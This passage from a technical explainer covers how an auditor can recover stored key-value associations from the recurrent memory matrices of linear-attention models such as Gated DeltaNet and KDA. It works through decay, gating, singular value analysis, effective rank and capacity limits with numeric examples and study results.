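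A mistake about β has a milder effect. Suppose the second write had β = 0.5, which gives u2 = (−0.3, 0.5). An auditor who assumes β = 1 gets (−0.3, 0.5) + (0.6, 0) = (0.3, 0.5), which is what a read with k2 would have returned right after the write, rather than v2. Even with the correct β, values from weak writes are hard to recover, because dividing by β = 0.1 makes any error in the recovered residual ten times as large.

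Rebuilding is mainly useful when a log contains the keys and strengths but not the values, or to check that a snapshot and a log belong together. As with additive matrices, you can't recover separate residuals for more than 128 tokens from a head with 128-dimensional keys.

For longer texts, it can help to have two snapshots of the matrix. *REWY* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the residuals within a block of tokens as a system of equations that includes the matrix at the start of the block. The paper uses these equations to speed up training, but an auditor can use them to rebuild values. Without decay, subtracting the earlier snapshot from the later one leaves only the writes in between. If there were at most 128 writes and their keys are known and linearly independent, the auditor can recover their residuals. The earlier snapshot then shows what the matrix returned for each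 key before the block, so the auditor doesn't need a list of the older items.

### Scalar decay

The delta rule edits the matrix along one key at a time, so it can't quickly clear out old material when the text changes subject. To fix this, Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, added a decay gate. At each token, a Gated DeltaNet head computes a number α between 0 and 1 and shrinks the matrix before the delta rule reads it:

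S̄ = α S

u = β(v − S̄ k)

S ← S̄ + u kᵀ

Qwen3-Next, one of Alibaba's models, has this layer in 36 of its 48 layers.

In the final matrix, decay scales each term u_i k_iᵀ of the residual form by f_i, the product of all α values after token i. The keys keep their directions, so the unbinding vectors still separate the items, but they return f_i u_i instead of u_i. The table shows the example under three rules, with β = 1 throughout and α = 0.5 at the second token in the last row.

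| Rule | Matrix S | Read with k1 | Read with k2 | Unbinding, item 1 | Unbinding, item 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | [[1, 0], [0.6, 0.8]] | (1, 0.6) | (0.6, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Delta | [[0.64, −0.48], [0.6, 0.8]] | (0.64, 0.6) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (−0.6, 1) |
| Delta with decay | [[0.32, −0.24], [0.6, 0.8]] | (0.32, 0.6) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0) | (−0.3, 1) |

In the last row, the older value has the right direction but half its original length. The second residual has also changed, because the decay left less of v1 to subtract.

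Even if α is 0.99 at every token, an item loses half its size in 69 tokens. After about 550 tokens, it is down to 0.4% of its original size, which is about the largest relative rounding error in bfloat16. If the snapshot uses that format and recent items dominate the matrix entries, older items of similar original size may be lost to rounding. But α depends on the text and can stay close to 1 for long stretches, so you can't tell how much of an item is left from the number of tokens alone.

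Yang and colleagues tested how decay affects retention by hiding an item in a long text and asking the model for it. Their 1.3-billion-parameter models had trained on texts of 4,000 tokens. In repetitive filler text of 8,000 tokens, DeltaNet, which has no decay, found the item 98.8% of the time. Gated DeltaNet, which adds decay, found it 91.8% of the time, and Mamba-2, which uses decay and additive writes, found it 30.4% of the time.

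The ranking changed when the researchers hid a number in real essays of 4,000 tokens. DeltaNet retrieved it 18.6% of the time, Mamba-2 56.2% and Gated DeltaNet 92.2%. They reason that the filler gives a model little to store, so decay only does harm, whereas essays fill the matrix with material that a model can't clear without decay. These scores measure complete models rather than their matrices, but they suggest that an item missing from a snapshot could have decayed in one model and been obscured by other items in another.

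### Channel-wise decay

Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Kimi Linear*, gives every key channel its own decay factor.

The update is the same as in Gated DeltaNet, except that S̄ = S D, where D is a diagonal matrix with one factor for each channel. D multiplies S from the right because, as Cerruti and colleagues explain, the decay acts along the keys. It shrinks the columns of S at different rates. In the residual form, this gives

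S = Σ_i u_i (f_i ⊙ k_i)ᵀ

where f_i is now a vector, with the product of all later decay factors for each channel, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Hatamizadeh and colleagues use keys rescaled in this way to compute the matrix at the end of each block of tokens.

Channel-wise decay changes the direction of a stored key as well as its length. Suppose the matrix holds only v2 = (0, 1) under k2 = (0.6, 0.8), and later tokens leave the first key channel intact but shrink the second to a quarter of its value. The stored key is now (0.6, 0.2), about 35 degrees from the original. A read with k2 returns 0.52 v2, but a read with k1 = (1, 0), under which nothing is stored, returns 0.6 v2. An auditor who ranks candidate keys by the size of the response would therefore pick k1 instead of k2.

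If the auditor knows the decay factors, they can replace the original keys with the rescaled ones in the key overlap matrix. The unbinding vectors then work as before and return the residual values. To rebuild the original values, the auditor must also include the decay up to the time of each write in the formula's overlaps.

For a single item, the auditor can divide each entry of the query by the fraction that survived in that channel. This turns k2 into (0.6, 3.2), which returns exactly v2. However, the division can also amplify an error in the matrix by a factor of about 3.3. A recent item under the key (0, 1), which has not decayed, would dominate the result by adding 3.2 times its own value.

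Old items also become harder to separate from one another. If k1 decays the same way, it stays at (1, 0), while k2 becomes (0.6, 0.2). The overlap between their directions rises from 0.6 to about 0.95. Keys that differ mainly in fast-decaying channels become nearly parallel, and the inverse of their overlap matrix becomes unstable.

An auditor who has only a snapshot and candidate keys doesn't know the decay factors, because each head computes them from the text between the write and the snapshot. The same candidate key can require very different queries depending on when the model wrote the item, so a weak response in a KDA layer is poor evidence that nothing is stored, even if the candidate key is exactly right.

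### Separate gates for erasing and writing

In all these versions of the delta rule, the number β controls both how much old content the write removes and how much new content it adds. Gated DeltaNet-2, the layer proposed by Hatamizadeh and colleagues, keeps KDA's decay but replaces β with two vectors. The erase gate b has one entry per key channel and the write gate w has one entry per value channel, all between 0 and 1. With S̄ = S D, the update is

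u = w ⊙ v − S̄(b ⊙ k)

S ← S̄ + u kᵀ

The layer is equivalent to KDA when every entry of both gates equals β. At 1.3 billion parameters, the layer had the best overall results among the recurrent designs its authors compared, with the clearest gains on retrieval from long texts.

The model still writes the residual u under the key k, so unbinding with the rescaled keys recovers u. Rebuilding from u gives w ⊙ v instead of v, so the auditor has to divide each entry by its write gate in w to get v. An entry can't be recovered if its gate was near zero, because almost none of it was written to the matrix.

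The newest item also no longer has to read back cleanly. Right after the write, a query with its key returns

S k = w ⊙ v + S̄((1 − b) ⊙ k)

The second term is old content that the erase gate left in place. In the two-item example, with no decay and w = (1, 1), an erase gate of (0, 1) blocks the only channel where the first item overlaps with k2. The write then removes nothing, so a read with k2 returns (0.6, 1), as it does under the additive rule.

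Erasing can increase old content. Suppose the matrix holds a value v under the key (0.8, −0.6), which is orthogonal to k2. Under the ordinary delta rule, a write under k2 does not change this item. With the erase gate (1, 0), the head reads with (0.6, 0) instead of k2, gets 0.48 v, and subtracts it along k2, where the item had no content. A query with k2 now returns −0.48 v from the old item. The item's contribution to the matrix has grown by 11%.

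This growth can build up over many tokens. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Gated DeltaNet-2*, trained models with this layer on texts of 64,000 tokens. Three of 8 pretraining runs and 4 of 8 post-training runs failed because the numbers became invalid. They then replayed the text that triggered one failure, with all new content switched off after the first 64 tokens. The matrices in the Gated DeltaNet and KDA models shrank, while the Gated DeltaNet-2 matrix kept growing.

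In the ordinary replay of that text, the matrix's effective rank (the sum of its squared entries divided by the square of its largest singular value) fell to almost one before the numbers overflowed. A single direction then outweighs all the others, so most stored items would be very hard to detect. The training loss doesn't always show the problem. One run finished normally even though a matrix entry had reached about 3 × 10³⁶.

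Zhang and colleagues fix this by using the same vector, √b ⊙ k, to read and remove the old content. They also add a second, smaller write in a different direction to make up for new content that the erase gate would otherwise hold back. On a set of long-text tasks at 128,000 tokens, their purely recurrent model averaged 11.6%, compared with 4.8% for the original. An auditor of this version has to account for two write directions per token instead of one.

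The extra gates also make a write log larger. For a head with keys and values of 128 entries, each token adds 640 numbers to the log instead of KDA's 385, so the log is larger than the matrix after 26 tokens.

### The size of a write

The residual form gives a measure of how much each token changed the matrix. The write adds u kᵀ, whose Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is ‖u‖‖k‖. For a key of length 1, this is ‖u‖, or β times the length of the error v − S̄ k. A token therefore scores high only if the value read from the matrix, S̄ k, was far from v and the write strength β was large.

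In the example, the first write has size 1 and the second about 1.17, because the second also cancels part of v1. If the matrix had already returned v2 for k2, the second write would have had size 0. The measure doesn't include what decay removes at the same token.

Cui (2026), in *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention*, uses write size to decide what a model should store outside the matrix. The design, called HOLA, adds a small cache to every Gated DeltaNet layer. The cache holds exact keys and values for the 64 tokens with the largest writes so far and for the tokens in the current block. The model reads the cache with softmax attention and adds the result to the ordinary read of the matrix. LoLA, described earlier, also caches selected pairs, but it selects them by testing how badly the matrix recalls them. HOLA selects them by write size, which the layer already computes and which never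 changes after the write.

Cui trained models with 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens. On Wikipedia text, the cache reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 27.3 to 22.9. An otherwise identical model that cached the most recent tokens reached 25.0. The difference was larger when the models had to retrieve an item from 32,000 tokens of text. The model without a cache succeeded 14% of the time, the one that cached recent tokens 24%, and HOLA 58%. These figures come from one training run per model, with up to 100 test texts per task.

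A comparison with 46-million-parameter models tested whether both parts of the measure, β and the error, matter. The models had to predict a number that appeared early in a 4,000-token text. Accuracy was 55% with no cache and 67% with a cache that selected tokens by write size, ‖u‖. It fell to 22% when the cache selected tokens by the error alone, and to 42% when it used β times the length of the value. For an auditor with a write log, this suggests ranking tokens by ‖u‖ rather than by how surprising their values were.

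Some of HOLA's improvement comes from how it scales the queries and keys. In the small models, perplexity stayed between 70.1 and 71.5 whichever score was used to choose the tokens. It fell to 59.5 only after Cui changed the scaling so that a read of the cache could pick out single entries instead of averaging many.

Cui describes the tokens with large writes as the ones that the matrix represents worst, which is true only just before the write. Immediately after a write with β = 1 and a key of length 1, the matrix returns even the most surprising value exactly. Later writes and decay determine how much of that value remains in a snapshot, so a large write shows that a token once changed the matrix a great deal but doesn't show that its value is still there.

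## What do the singular values and singular vectors reveal?

The methods described so far all start from keys, which an auditor with only a snapshot may not have. The singular value decomposition (SVD) needs only the matrix. It shows how many directions the matrix uses and how strongly it uses each, but those directions are usually mixtures of stored items.

### A matrix as a ranked sum

The SVD writes any matrix as a sum of outer products:

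S = σ1 a1 c1ᵀ + σ2 a2 c2ᵀ + …

The singular values σ are never negative and are ordered from largest to smallest. The left singular vectors a have one entry per value channel, and the right singular vectors c have one entry per key channel. Within each set, the vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another.

The formula looks like a list of associations, with a1 stored under the key c1 at strength σ1, and so on. A read with c1 returns σ1 a1, with no interference from the other terms. No query of length 1 returns a longer vector than c1, and c2 returns the longest among those at right angles to c1. Keeping only the first r terms gives the closest possible r-term approximation to S.

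### What the keys and values allow

The number of nonzero singular values is the rank of the matrix. S starts at zero, and each write adds one outer product, which raises the rank by at most one. *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to prove that the rank of a d × d matrix after t tokens is at most min(t, d), under both the additive rule and the delta rule. The memory matrix of a Kimi K3 head therefore has at most 20 nonzero singular values after 20 tokens, and never more than 128.

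The keys and values also limit the directions of the singular vectors. *The Key to State Reduction in Linear Attention* (Nazari and Rusch, 2026) proves that the row space of S lies within the span of the keys, and its column space within the span of the values. Every right singular vector with a nonzero singular value is therefore a weighted sum of keys, and the matching left singular vector is a weighted sum of values. For the delta rule, the result for keys follows from the residual form in the previous section, which keeps the original keys, and the result for values follows from the surviving-value form, which keeps the original values. The proof allows for one decay factor per head. With channel-wise decay, the right singular vectors are weighted sums of the rescaled keys instead.

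In a short text, an auditor can use this to reject a candidate key without knowing any of the stored ones. In the earlier example, the matrix held only v1 under k1, and a plain read with k2 gave a misleading response. The matrix's only right singular vector with a nonzero singular value is (1, 0). Since k2 = (0.6, 0.8) is not a multiple of that vector, nothing can be stored under k2. The test requires linearly independent values, because otherwise items can cancel and remove their keys from the row space. It cannot reject any key once the stored keys span the whole key space, which can happen after 128 tokens.

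### Why singular vectors are usually not the stored items

The additive two-item matrix, [[1, 0], [0.6, 0.8]], has these singular values and vectors:

σ1 = 1.265, a1 = (0.71, 0.71), c1 = (0.89, 0.45)

σ2 = 0.632, a2 = (0.71, −0.71), c2 = (0.45, −0.89)

The leading pair of singular vectors consists of the sum of the two keys and the sum of the two values, each scaled to length 1. The second pair consists of the differences, scaled the same way, so none of the four vectors is a stored key or value.

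The ranking is misleading too. The first term of the sum, [[0.8, 0.4], [0.8, 0.4]], accounts for 80% of the sum of squared entries of S. If the auditor keeps only that term, reads with k1 and k2 both return (0.8, 0.8), because all the information about which value belongs to which key is in the weaker term. That term gets weaker as the keys become more alike. For two keys of length 1 with overlap ρ, and orthogonal values of length 1, the singular values are √(1 + ρ) and √(1 − ρ), or 1.41 and 0.10 at an overlap of 0.99.

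A read with c1, which the model never stored, has length 1.265, while reads with k1 and k2 each have length 1.17. An auditor who ranks candidate keys by read length would therefore place c1 above both stored keys.

Singular vectors match the stored items if the keys are orthogonal to one another, the values are too, and no two items have the same strength (the length of the value times the length of the key). Even then, the signs of both vectors in a pair can be flipped together. The strengths matter because two equally strong items with orthogonal keys and values have equal singular values, so rotating both pairs of vectors by the same angle gives an equally valid SVD. If the two keys then overlap by as little as 0.01, the singular vectors become sums and differences of the two items' vectors, about 45 degrees away from either item.

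An unusually strong item is much easier to find. If v1 were (10, 0) instead of (1, 0), the leading left singular vector would be about 3.5 degrees from the direction of v1, and the leading right singular vector would be only 0.3 degrees from k1.

The delta rule can also bring the singular vectors closer to the stored items. The delta-rule matrix from the example, [[0.64, −0.48], [0.6, 0.8]], has singular values 1 and 0.8. Its leading pair of singular vectors is v2 and k2, the newest item. The second pair is v1 and (0.8, −0.6), which is the part of k1 that remained after the second write, rescaled to length 1. When keys have length 1, a write with β = 1 always leaves the older content orthogonal to the newest key. The match is exact here because the two values also happen to be orthogonal, but later writes generally destroy it.

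Groups of singular vectors are more informative than single ones. If the first ten singular values are much larger than the rest, the first ten right singular vectors span the part of the key space that holds most of the stored content, even if none of them is a key. To find out what that part represents, the auditor must compare it with candidate keys from the same head. Nazari and Rusch show that in DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet, rotating all of a head's keys and queries in the same way leaves every read unchanged. The rotation preserves the singular values but also rotates the right singular vectors, so their individual entries have no fixed meaning. KDA doesn't have this symmetry because each decay rate applies to a particular channel.

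### Three definitions of effective rank

The exact rank of a real snapshot is rarely useful, since rounding alone makes nearly all the singular values nonzero. Researchers use an effective rank instead, but its three common definitions can give very different values.

A threshold count is the number of singular values above a chosen fraction of the largest one. The stable rank, the measure used earlier for Gated DeltaNet-2, is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. The entropy-based rank is exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), where p_i is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. If a matrix has r equal nonzero singular values and the rest are zero, all three measures equal r.

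Suppose a head has read 128 tokens with orthonormal keys and orthonormal values, and its matrix shrinks by 10% before each write. The singular values are then 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, down to about 0.0000015, and the singular vectors match the tokens' keys and values from newest to oldest.

| Measure | 128 items with decay | Two-item example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | 128 | 2 |
| Count above 10⁻⁴ of the largest | 88 | 2 |
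| Count above 10⁻² of the largest | 44 | 2 |
| Entropy-based rank | 26 | 1.89 |
| Stable rank | 5.3 | 1.25 |

The head uses more than two thirds of its capacity by the first count, but about 4% by the stable rank. The count includes faint items that would barely show up in most reads, while the stable rank mainly reflects the few strongest items.

A low threshold also makes the count sensitive to the number format. Rounding a matrix to bfloat16 adds an error of roughly 0.17% of its overall size, spread over as many as 128 directions. If the matrix stores a single item, the error in each direction is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ of the largest singular value, so the count at a threshold of 10⁻⁴ could be several dozen instead of one.

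### High-rank and low-rank heads in Qwen3-Next

Sun and colleagues applied the threshold count, at 10⁻⁴, to the Gated DeltaNet layers of Qwen3-Next. The heads fell into two groups of roughly equal size. In one group, the count rose with the number of tokens to nearly the limit of 128. In the other, it stayed very low throughout the text. Both kinds of head appeared in layers throughout the model, in no obvious pattern.

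Heads mostly stayed in the same group. When Sun and colleagues ranked the heads of a layer by effective rank at two distant points in a text, the correlation between the rankings was above 0.90 in most layers. The same heads had low effective rank in ordinary prose, program code and mathematical papers. They conclude that training determines a head's group, and suggest that the cause lies in the weight matrices that produce keys and values.

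The paper also gives a proof that the pattern must persist once it has appeared, but the proof wrongly assumes that a rank that has stopped growing can never start growing again. A text that repeats a word for a while and then continues normally could make the rank stop growing and then start again. The pattern's stability is therefore an experimental finding about this model.

The ranks did drop when the input was an endless loop of rare characters or common numbers, and they rose and fell in time with the repetition. The limit on the row space explains at least part of this. A first-layer key depends on only four tokens, so a loop of ten tokens produces only ten different keys there, apart from those of the first three tokens, and the rank can't be much higher than ten. An auditor should consider the input text before concluding from a low rank that a head stores little.

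To test which heads matter, Sun and colleagues removed one group of heads at a time, without retraining, from the Instruct and Thinking versions of the model. They then measured accuracy on two sets of math problems (MATH-500 and GSM8K) and on needle retrieval, which asks for a fact hidden in a long text.

| Model | Heads removed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Needle retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | None | 75.0% | 100.0% | 93.8% |
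| Instruct | High-rank | 68.8% | 96.9% | 90.6% |
| Instruct | Low-rank | 25.0% | 75.0% | 46.9% |
| Thinking | None | 78.1% | 96.9% | 90.6% |
| Thinking | High-rank | 65.6% | 90.6% | 62.5% |
| Thinking | Low-rank | 25.0% | 75.0% | 43.8% |

Removing the low-rank heads did by far the most damage to the Instruct model, and Sun and colleagues describe the high-rank heads as redundant. The Thinking model's results contradict this, since its needle retrieval fell from 90.6% to 62.5% without the high-rank heads. Every score in the table is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests that each test had about 32 items. If so, removing the high-rank heads made the Instruct model retrieve one fewer needle and the Thinking model nine fewer. Chance could easily explain the first difference but probably not the second.

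Fast decay is a simpler explanation for the low counts than selective writing. In the example with 128 items, the count is 88 when the matrix keeps 90% of its contents at each token, but it would be 14 if it kept half and 4 if it kept a tenth. Sun and colleagues suggest that high-rank heads store everything indiscriminately and fill up with noise, while low-rank heads store only what matters. But selective writing alone is unlikely to produce such low counts, because even a write with β = 0.01 would usually leave a singular value far above 10⁻⁴ of the largest.

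If fast decay is the reason, the low-rank heads hold little except the last few tokens, and removing them would damage the model's handling of the current sentence rather than its memory of the text. The large losses in mathematics fit this explanation. So does an example in which the model without its low-rank heads got stuck on whether 2 + (−3)i equals 2 − 3i and repeated itself until the answer broke off. The heads whose removal harms the model most may therefore reveal the least about the earlier text. An auditor could check this explanation by recording the decay gates.

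### Low stable rank and noisy queries

Nazari and Rusch, in a paper later titled *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*, divide the stable rank by the largest possible rank, d, and call the result rank utilization. In a DeltaNet model with 370 million parameters, it averaged 0.053 across heads and ranged from 0.01 to 0.16. For their 128 × 128 matrices, that is an average stable rank of about 6.8, with a range from just over 1 to about 20. In one randomly chosen head, they found a few large singular values followed by a long tail of small ones.

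They argue that such an uneven spectrum makes reads more sensitive to errors in the query. The worst case is a query that points along the weakest right singular vector, with an error along the strongest. The relative error of the read is then κ(S) = σ1/σ_d times the relative error of the query. In the two-item example, κ is 1.265/0.632 = 2, so a 1% error in the query can become a 2% error in the read. For a matrix without zero singular values, they prove that

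κ(S) ≥ √(d / stable rank)

which is one divided by the square root of the utilization. A DeltaNet head with the average utilization therefore has a worst-case amplification of at least 4.3, and the heads with the lowest utilization one of about 10 or more.

The formula's lower bound on error amplification can be far below the worst case. In the example with 128 decaying items, the bound is 4.9, but the worst case is about 650,000. Reads with stored keys amplify errors much less, because a stored key rarely points along the weakest direction. For the query k1 in the two-item example, an error can grow by a factor of at most 1.08.

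The auditor's corrected queries are more exposed because they rely on the weaker directions. For the unbinding vector (1, −0.75), the largest factor is 1.58. A low stable rank is therefore a bigger concern for an auditor who plans to remove interference than for one who only makes plain reads.

For the additive rule, Nazari and Rusch also prove a lower bound on the stable rank. The bound shrinks as the keys become more alike and can be too low to be informative. In the two-item example it is 0.5, but any nonzero matrix has a stable rank of at least 1.

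### Removing half of the key channels

If most of a matrix's directions contribute little, a smaller matrix might work as well. Nazari and Rusch tested this by removing the same channels from a head's keys and queries, which removes the corresponding columns of S. Of their two best methods, one keeps the channels that are hardest to reconstruct from one another, and the other keeps those with the largest effect on the model's loss.

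One experiment removed half of the key channels from a Gated DeltaNet model with 1.3 billion parameters, then briefly retrained it. Average accuracy on a set of general language tasks fell from 59.4% to 58.0% with the first method and 58.3% with the second. Removing channels at random worked almost as well, at 57.8%. The model evidently didn't depend on any particular half of its channels for these tasks.

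Retrieval declined more. With half the channels chosen by the first method, the model's success rate at finding a needle fell from 81.3% to 61.9% in texts of 4,000 tokens, and from 93.1% to 81.9% in texts of 2,000 tokens, the length used in retraining. The directions that ordinary prediction doesn't need therefore seem to help preserve specific details, as the weaker term does in the two-item example.

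On the same test, the hybrid model Qwen3.5 9B retrieved the needle every time, with or without half the key channels in its Gated DeltaNet layers. Nazari and Rusch take this as support for the idea that its ordinary attention layers do the long-range retrieval. A correct answer from a hybrid is therefore poor evidence that its memory matrices hold the answer.

The stable rank can fall only slightly when a model loses something useful, as another of their measurements shows. They removed three quarters of the key channels from the 370-million-parameter DeltaNet without retraining it. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 29.8 to 41.6, but the average stable rank only fell from about 6.8 to 5.4. The average utilization rose from 0.053 to 0.170 because the maximum rank fell from 128 to 32.

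Removing the directions in which the keys vary least, rather than whole channels, failed completely in ordinary DeltaNet models, because such directions combine several channels and each channel has its own short convolution. Nazari and Rusch therefore trained a model in which all channels of a head share one convolution filter. Removing the half of the directions with the least variation raised perplexity from 29.6 to 155.8, while removing whole channels according to their effect on the loss raised it only to 33.7. This might mean that the directions with little variation matter, but changing the directions also disturbs the nonlinear function that the layer applies to each channel.

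### Do the two studies disagree?

Sun and colleagues found that about half the heads they examined were close to full rank, whereas Nazari and Rusch found that heads use about 5% of their capacity. These results don't conflict, because a threshold count and a stable rank can differ this much for the same matrix, as 88 and 5.3 do in the earlier example. The models also differ, since only Qwen3-Next has decay gates. The removal experiments aren't comparable, because one group removed entire heads without retraining, while the other thinned out every head and in most cases retrained the model afterwards.

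Sun and colleagues recommend that future designs favor low-rank matrices, while Nazari and Rusch want models to spread content more evenly over the available directions. *Scaling Linear Attention with Sparse State Expansion* (2025), from ByteDance, takes the second view. In its design, each token writes to only a few key channels, selected by their scores. The singular values of the resulting matrices had higher entropy, and the key channels held less similar content, which the paper treats as signs of a better memory. The design also retrieved information from long texts better than other linear-attention models did. But the design also enlarges the memory, so the gain can't be attributed to the more even spectrum alone.

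Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size*, study unused capacity through the model's outputs. They compute the effective rank of the matrix that describes how strongly each past input to a layer affects each future output. In the simplest form of linear attention, each entry of this matrix is the inner product of a past key and a later query, so a direction counts only if later queries use it, and the values play no part. If two items have different keys but the same value, S has rank 1, but this measure can be 2.

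The measure is called effective state-size. For layers whose weights and gates don't depend on the input, the exact rank of the table is the size of the smallest memory that could produce the same outputs. For layers with input-dependent gates, the rank is only a lower limit on that size. An auditor can't compute effective state-size from a snapshot, because it requires past keys and future queries. But it comes closer than the rank of S to measuring how much of the memory a model uses.

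Parnichkun and colleagues trained many small models to recall values from lists of key-value pairs. Effective state-size per pair predicted accuracy much better than nominal memory size per pair. Some models failed because they had filled their memory. Others had enough room but never learned to use it, which Parnichkun and colleagues call state collapse. With 128 pairs, state collapse occurred in models with decay but not in plain linear attention, which generally used more of its memory.

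Yet using more of the memory didn't make plain linear attention better at language. Parnichkun and colleagues tracked effective state-size in four one-billion-parameter models as they read past separator tokens, which mark the end of a segment of text. It dropped most clearly in a standard transformer, less in a model whose decay depends on the input, only slightly in one with fixed decay, and not at all in plain linear attention. The models ranked in the same order, from best to worst, at recalling word pairs from earlier in the text. Clearing old material at the right moment may therefore matter more than filling every direction.

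Parnichkun and colleagues saw similar drops in Falcon Mamba 7B, a publicly available recurrent model. If a model clears its memory at separators, a snapshot taken just after a separator could contain much less of the earlier text than one taken a few tokens before.

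## How many associations can be recovered from a matrix of a given size?

An auditor can reconstruct at most 128 arbitrary values exactly from a 128 × 128 matrix, but can identify more than 1,000 if each value comes from a known list. The number also depends on whether the matrix is the best possible one for the stored items or the one a write rule produces.

### Interference between random keys

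An auditor who doesn't know the keys can start by assuming that they point in independent random directions. Suppose an additive matrix holds N items, and all keys and values have length 1. A read with k_i then returns v_i plus each other value v_j multiplied by the overlap k_jᵀk_i.

Each overlap is as likely to be negative as positive, so it averages zero. Its square averages 1/d_k, because the squared components of a unit vector along d_k perpendicular axes add up to 1 and no axis is favored. In the squared length of the whole sum, the products of two different overlaps also average zero, which leaves only the N − 1 squared overlaps:

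expected squared length of the interference = (N − 1)/d_k

The signal has length 1, so this is also the ratio of interference energy (squared length) to signal energy. Qiao (2025) proves in *Attention as Conditioning* that the formula is exact for random keys and values of length 1. Zhong and colleagues derive nearly the same ratio, N/d_k, for keys and values with normally distributed entries.

The table shows the formula's results for keys with 128 entries. The last column is an estimate of how often the stored value has the largest inner product with the read, based on a normal approximation and assuming random values that also have 128 entries.

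| Items N | Interference energy | Interference length | Right value chosen from the N stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.34 | Practically always |
| 128 | 0.99 | 1.00 | Practically always |
| 1,024 | 7.99 | 2.83 | About 64% of the time |

With 128 items, the interference has the same length as the value, so the read is a poor reconstruction. The auditor can still identify the value because the interference is spread over 128 dimensions and little of it points towards any one candidate. With 1,024 items, the right value scores about 1, give or take 0.25, while the best of the 1,023 wrong values typically scores about 0.9.

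Some candidate always ranks first, even if nothing is stored under the key. With 1,024 items in the matrix, the best score for such a key is about 0.86, too close to 1 to tell whether an item is stored under it. With 128 items, the best score is only about 0.3, so a score near 1 is good evidence that the item is stored.

### Reconstruction and identification

Qiao proves separate bounds for reconstructing values and for identifying them. If the auditor tolerates a fixed relative error, the number of values that plain reads can reconstruct grows in proportion to d_k. If the auditor only has to select the right value from the stored set, and keys and values have the same length, the number of items the additive matrix can support grows as d_k², up to a logarithmic factor. Qiao does not prove that identifying more items is impossible.

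Qiao also simulated single matrices with d_k from 16 to 256 and found the largest number of items at which 95% of reads succeeded. For reconstruction, success meant a squared error below 25% of the value's squared length after the best rescaling. The number of items grew as d_k to the power 1.22 for reconstruction, where the theory predicts 1, and 1.89 for identification, where it predicts nearly 2. The reconstruction exponent is probably too high because small matrices fall further short of the large-size limit. For this error tolerance, that limit is one third of d_k, or about 43 items at d_k = 128.

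Unbinding with all the keys, as described earlier, raises the limit to 128 exact values. With more items than that, a poor reconstruction is not evidence that an item is missing. But with 16 items and random keys, a read that looks nothing like the expected value suggests that the item is absent, the candidate key is wrong, or the stored keys overlap much more than random ones.

### The threshold for ranking every value first

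Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, find the point at which perfect identification becomes impossible. They consider N keys and N values, all with d independent, normally distributed entries and lengths close to 1. A matrix succeeds if, for every key, the right value has a larger inner product with the read than any of the other N − 1 values. As the sizes grow, the critical point is

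d² = 2 N ln N

where ln is the natural logarithm. If d² is larger than this by a fixed percentage, a matrix that succeeds almost certainly exists. If it is smaller by a fixed percentage, almost certainly no matrix succeeds, even one chosen with full knowledge of the keys and values.

The logarithm appears because the right value must outscore the highest-scoring wrong value. In an additive matrix, the wrong values' scores have mean zero and standard deviation about √N/d, and the largest of N such scores is about √(2 ln N) times that standard deviation. Setting this largest score equal to 1, the typical score of the right value, gives the formula.

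To prove that no other matrix can do better, Barnfield and colleagues consider the matrices (v_i − v_j)k_iᵀ, one for each pair of a correct value v_i and a wrong value v_j. A matrix S that recovers every association must have a positive inner product with each of them. When there are too many items, a sum of some of these matrices with positive weights is zero. The inner product of S with that sum would have to be both positive and zero, so no such S exists.

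The additive matrix itself needs d² = 8 N ln N, four times as many entries for the same number of items. For a typical item, the correct value ranks first once d² exceeds 2 N ln N. But the scores of the correct values vary, and among N items a few will be unusually low. Barnfield and colleagues reach the optimum by setting aside a small share of the coordinates to strengthen only those weak items. A model that writes each token once, as it arrives, can't do this because the weak items can't be identified yet.

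In *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) found the same threshold by studying a simpler problem in which every key has its own independent list of candidates. They also calculated the limits for matrices of restricted rank. With at most half the full rank, the largest possible N ln N is 92% of the full-rank limit, so a head that uses half of its directions may have lost little of its capacity for identification. With at most a quarter of the full rank, the figure is 62%. For restricted ranks, they proved the exact limit only for the simpler problem.

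### Near the top of the list

When N grows in proportion to d², no matrix can rank the right value first for every key, but the right values can stay near the top. Barnfield and colleagues require the right value to score higher than the average score of its strongest competitors, for example the top 1%. Any value that passes must be in the top 1%. They calculate how many items a matrix can hold before more than a negligible share of them fail this test.

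The table applies these large-size formulas to a 128 × 128 matrix with random keys and values.

| What the auditor requires | Matrix | Approximate limit |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error below 25%, plain reads | Additive | 43 items |
| Exact values, all keys known | Additive | 128 items |
| Every value ranked first | Additive | 350 items |
| Every value ranked first | Best possible | 1,160 items |
| Nearly every value in the top 1% | Best possible | At least 2,020 items |
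| Nearly every value in the top 10% | Best possible | At least 4,030 items |

The figure of 1,160 is probably too low for a matrix of this size, since matrices in both groups' simulations stored more associations than the formula predicts. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction that would raise the limit to about 1,800.

With 4,096 items, the additive matrix does noticeably worse than the best matrix. By their approximation, it would rank about 76% of the right values in the top 10% of candidates and half in the top 2.3%, or roughly the first 95. A shortlist of that length could still help an auditor who has other evidence, such as a few candidate sentences.

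If an auditor fails to identify an item in an overloaded matrix, the item may still be stored there. One successful read doesn't show that the matrix is below the limit, because many items can still rank first after others have failed.

These limits apply when the auditor reads each item once and compares the result with a list of candidates. If the auditor knows the keys of an additive matrix, they can also subtract items they have already identified. Removing 512 of 1,024 items would cut the interference energy from 7.99 to 3.99 and make the rest easier to identify. Each mistaken subtraction adds a false item to the matrix, so it makes sense to start with the reads in which one candidate matches much better than the others.

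### Limits set by the write rule

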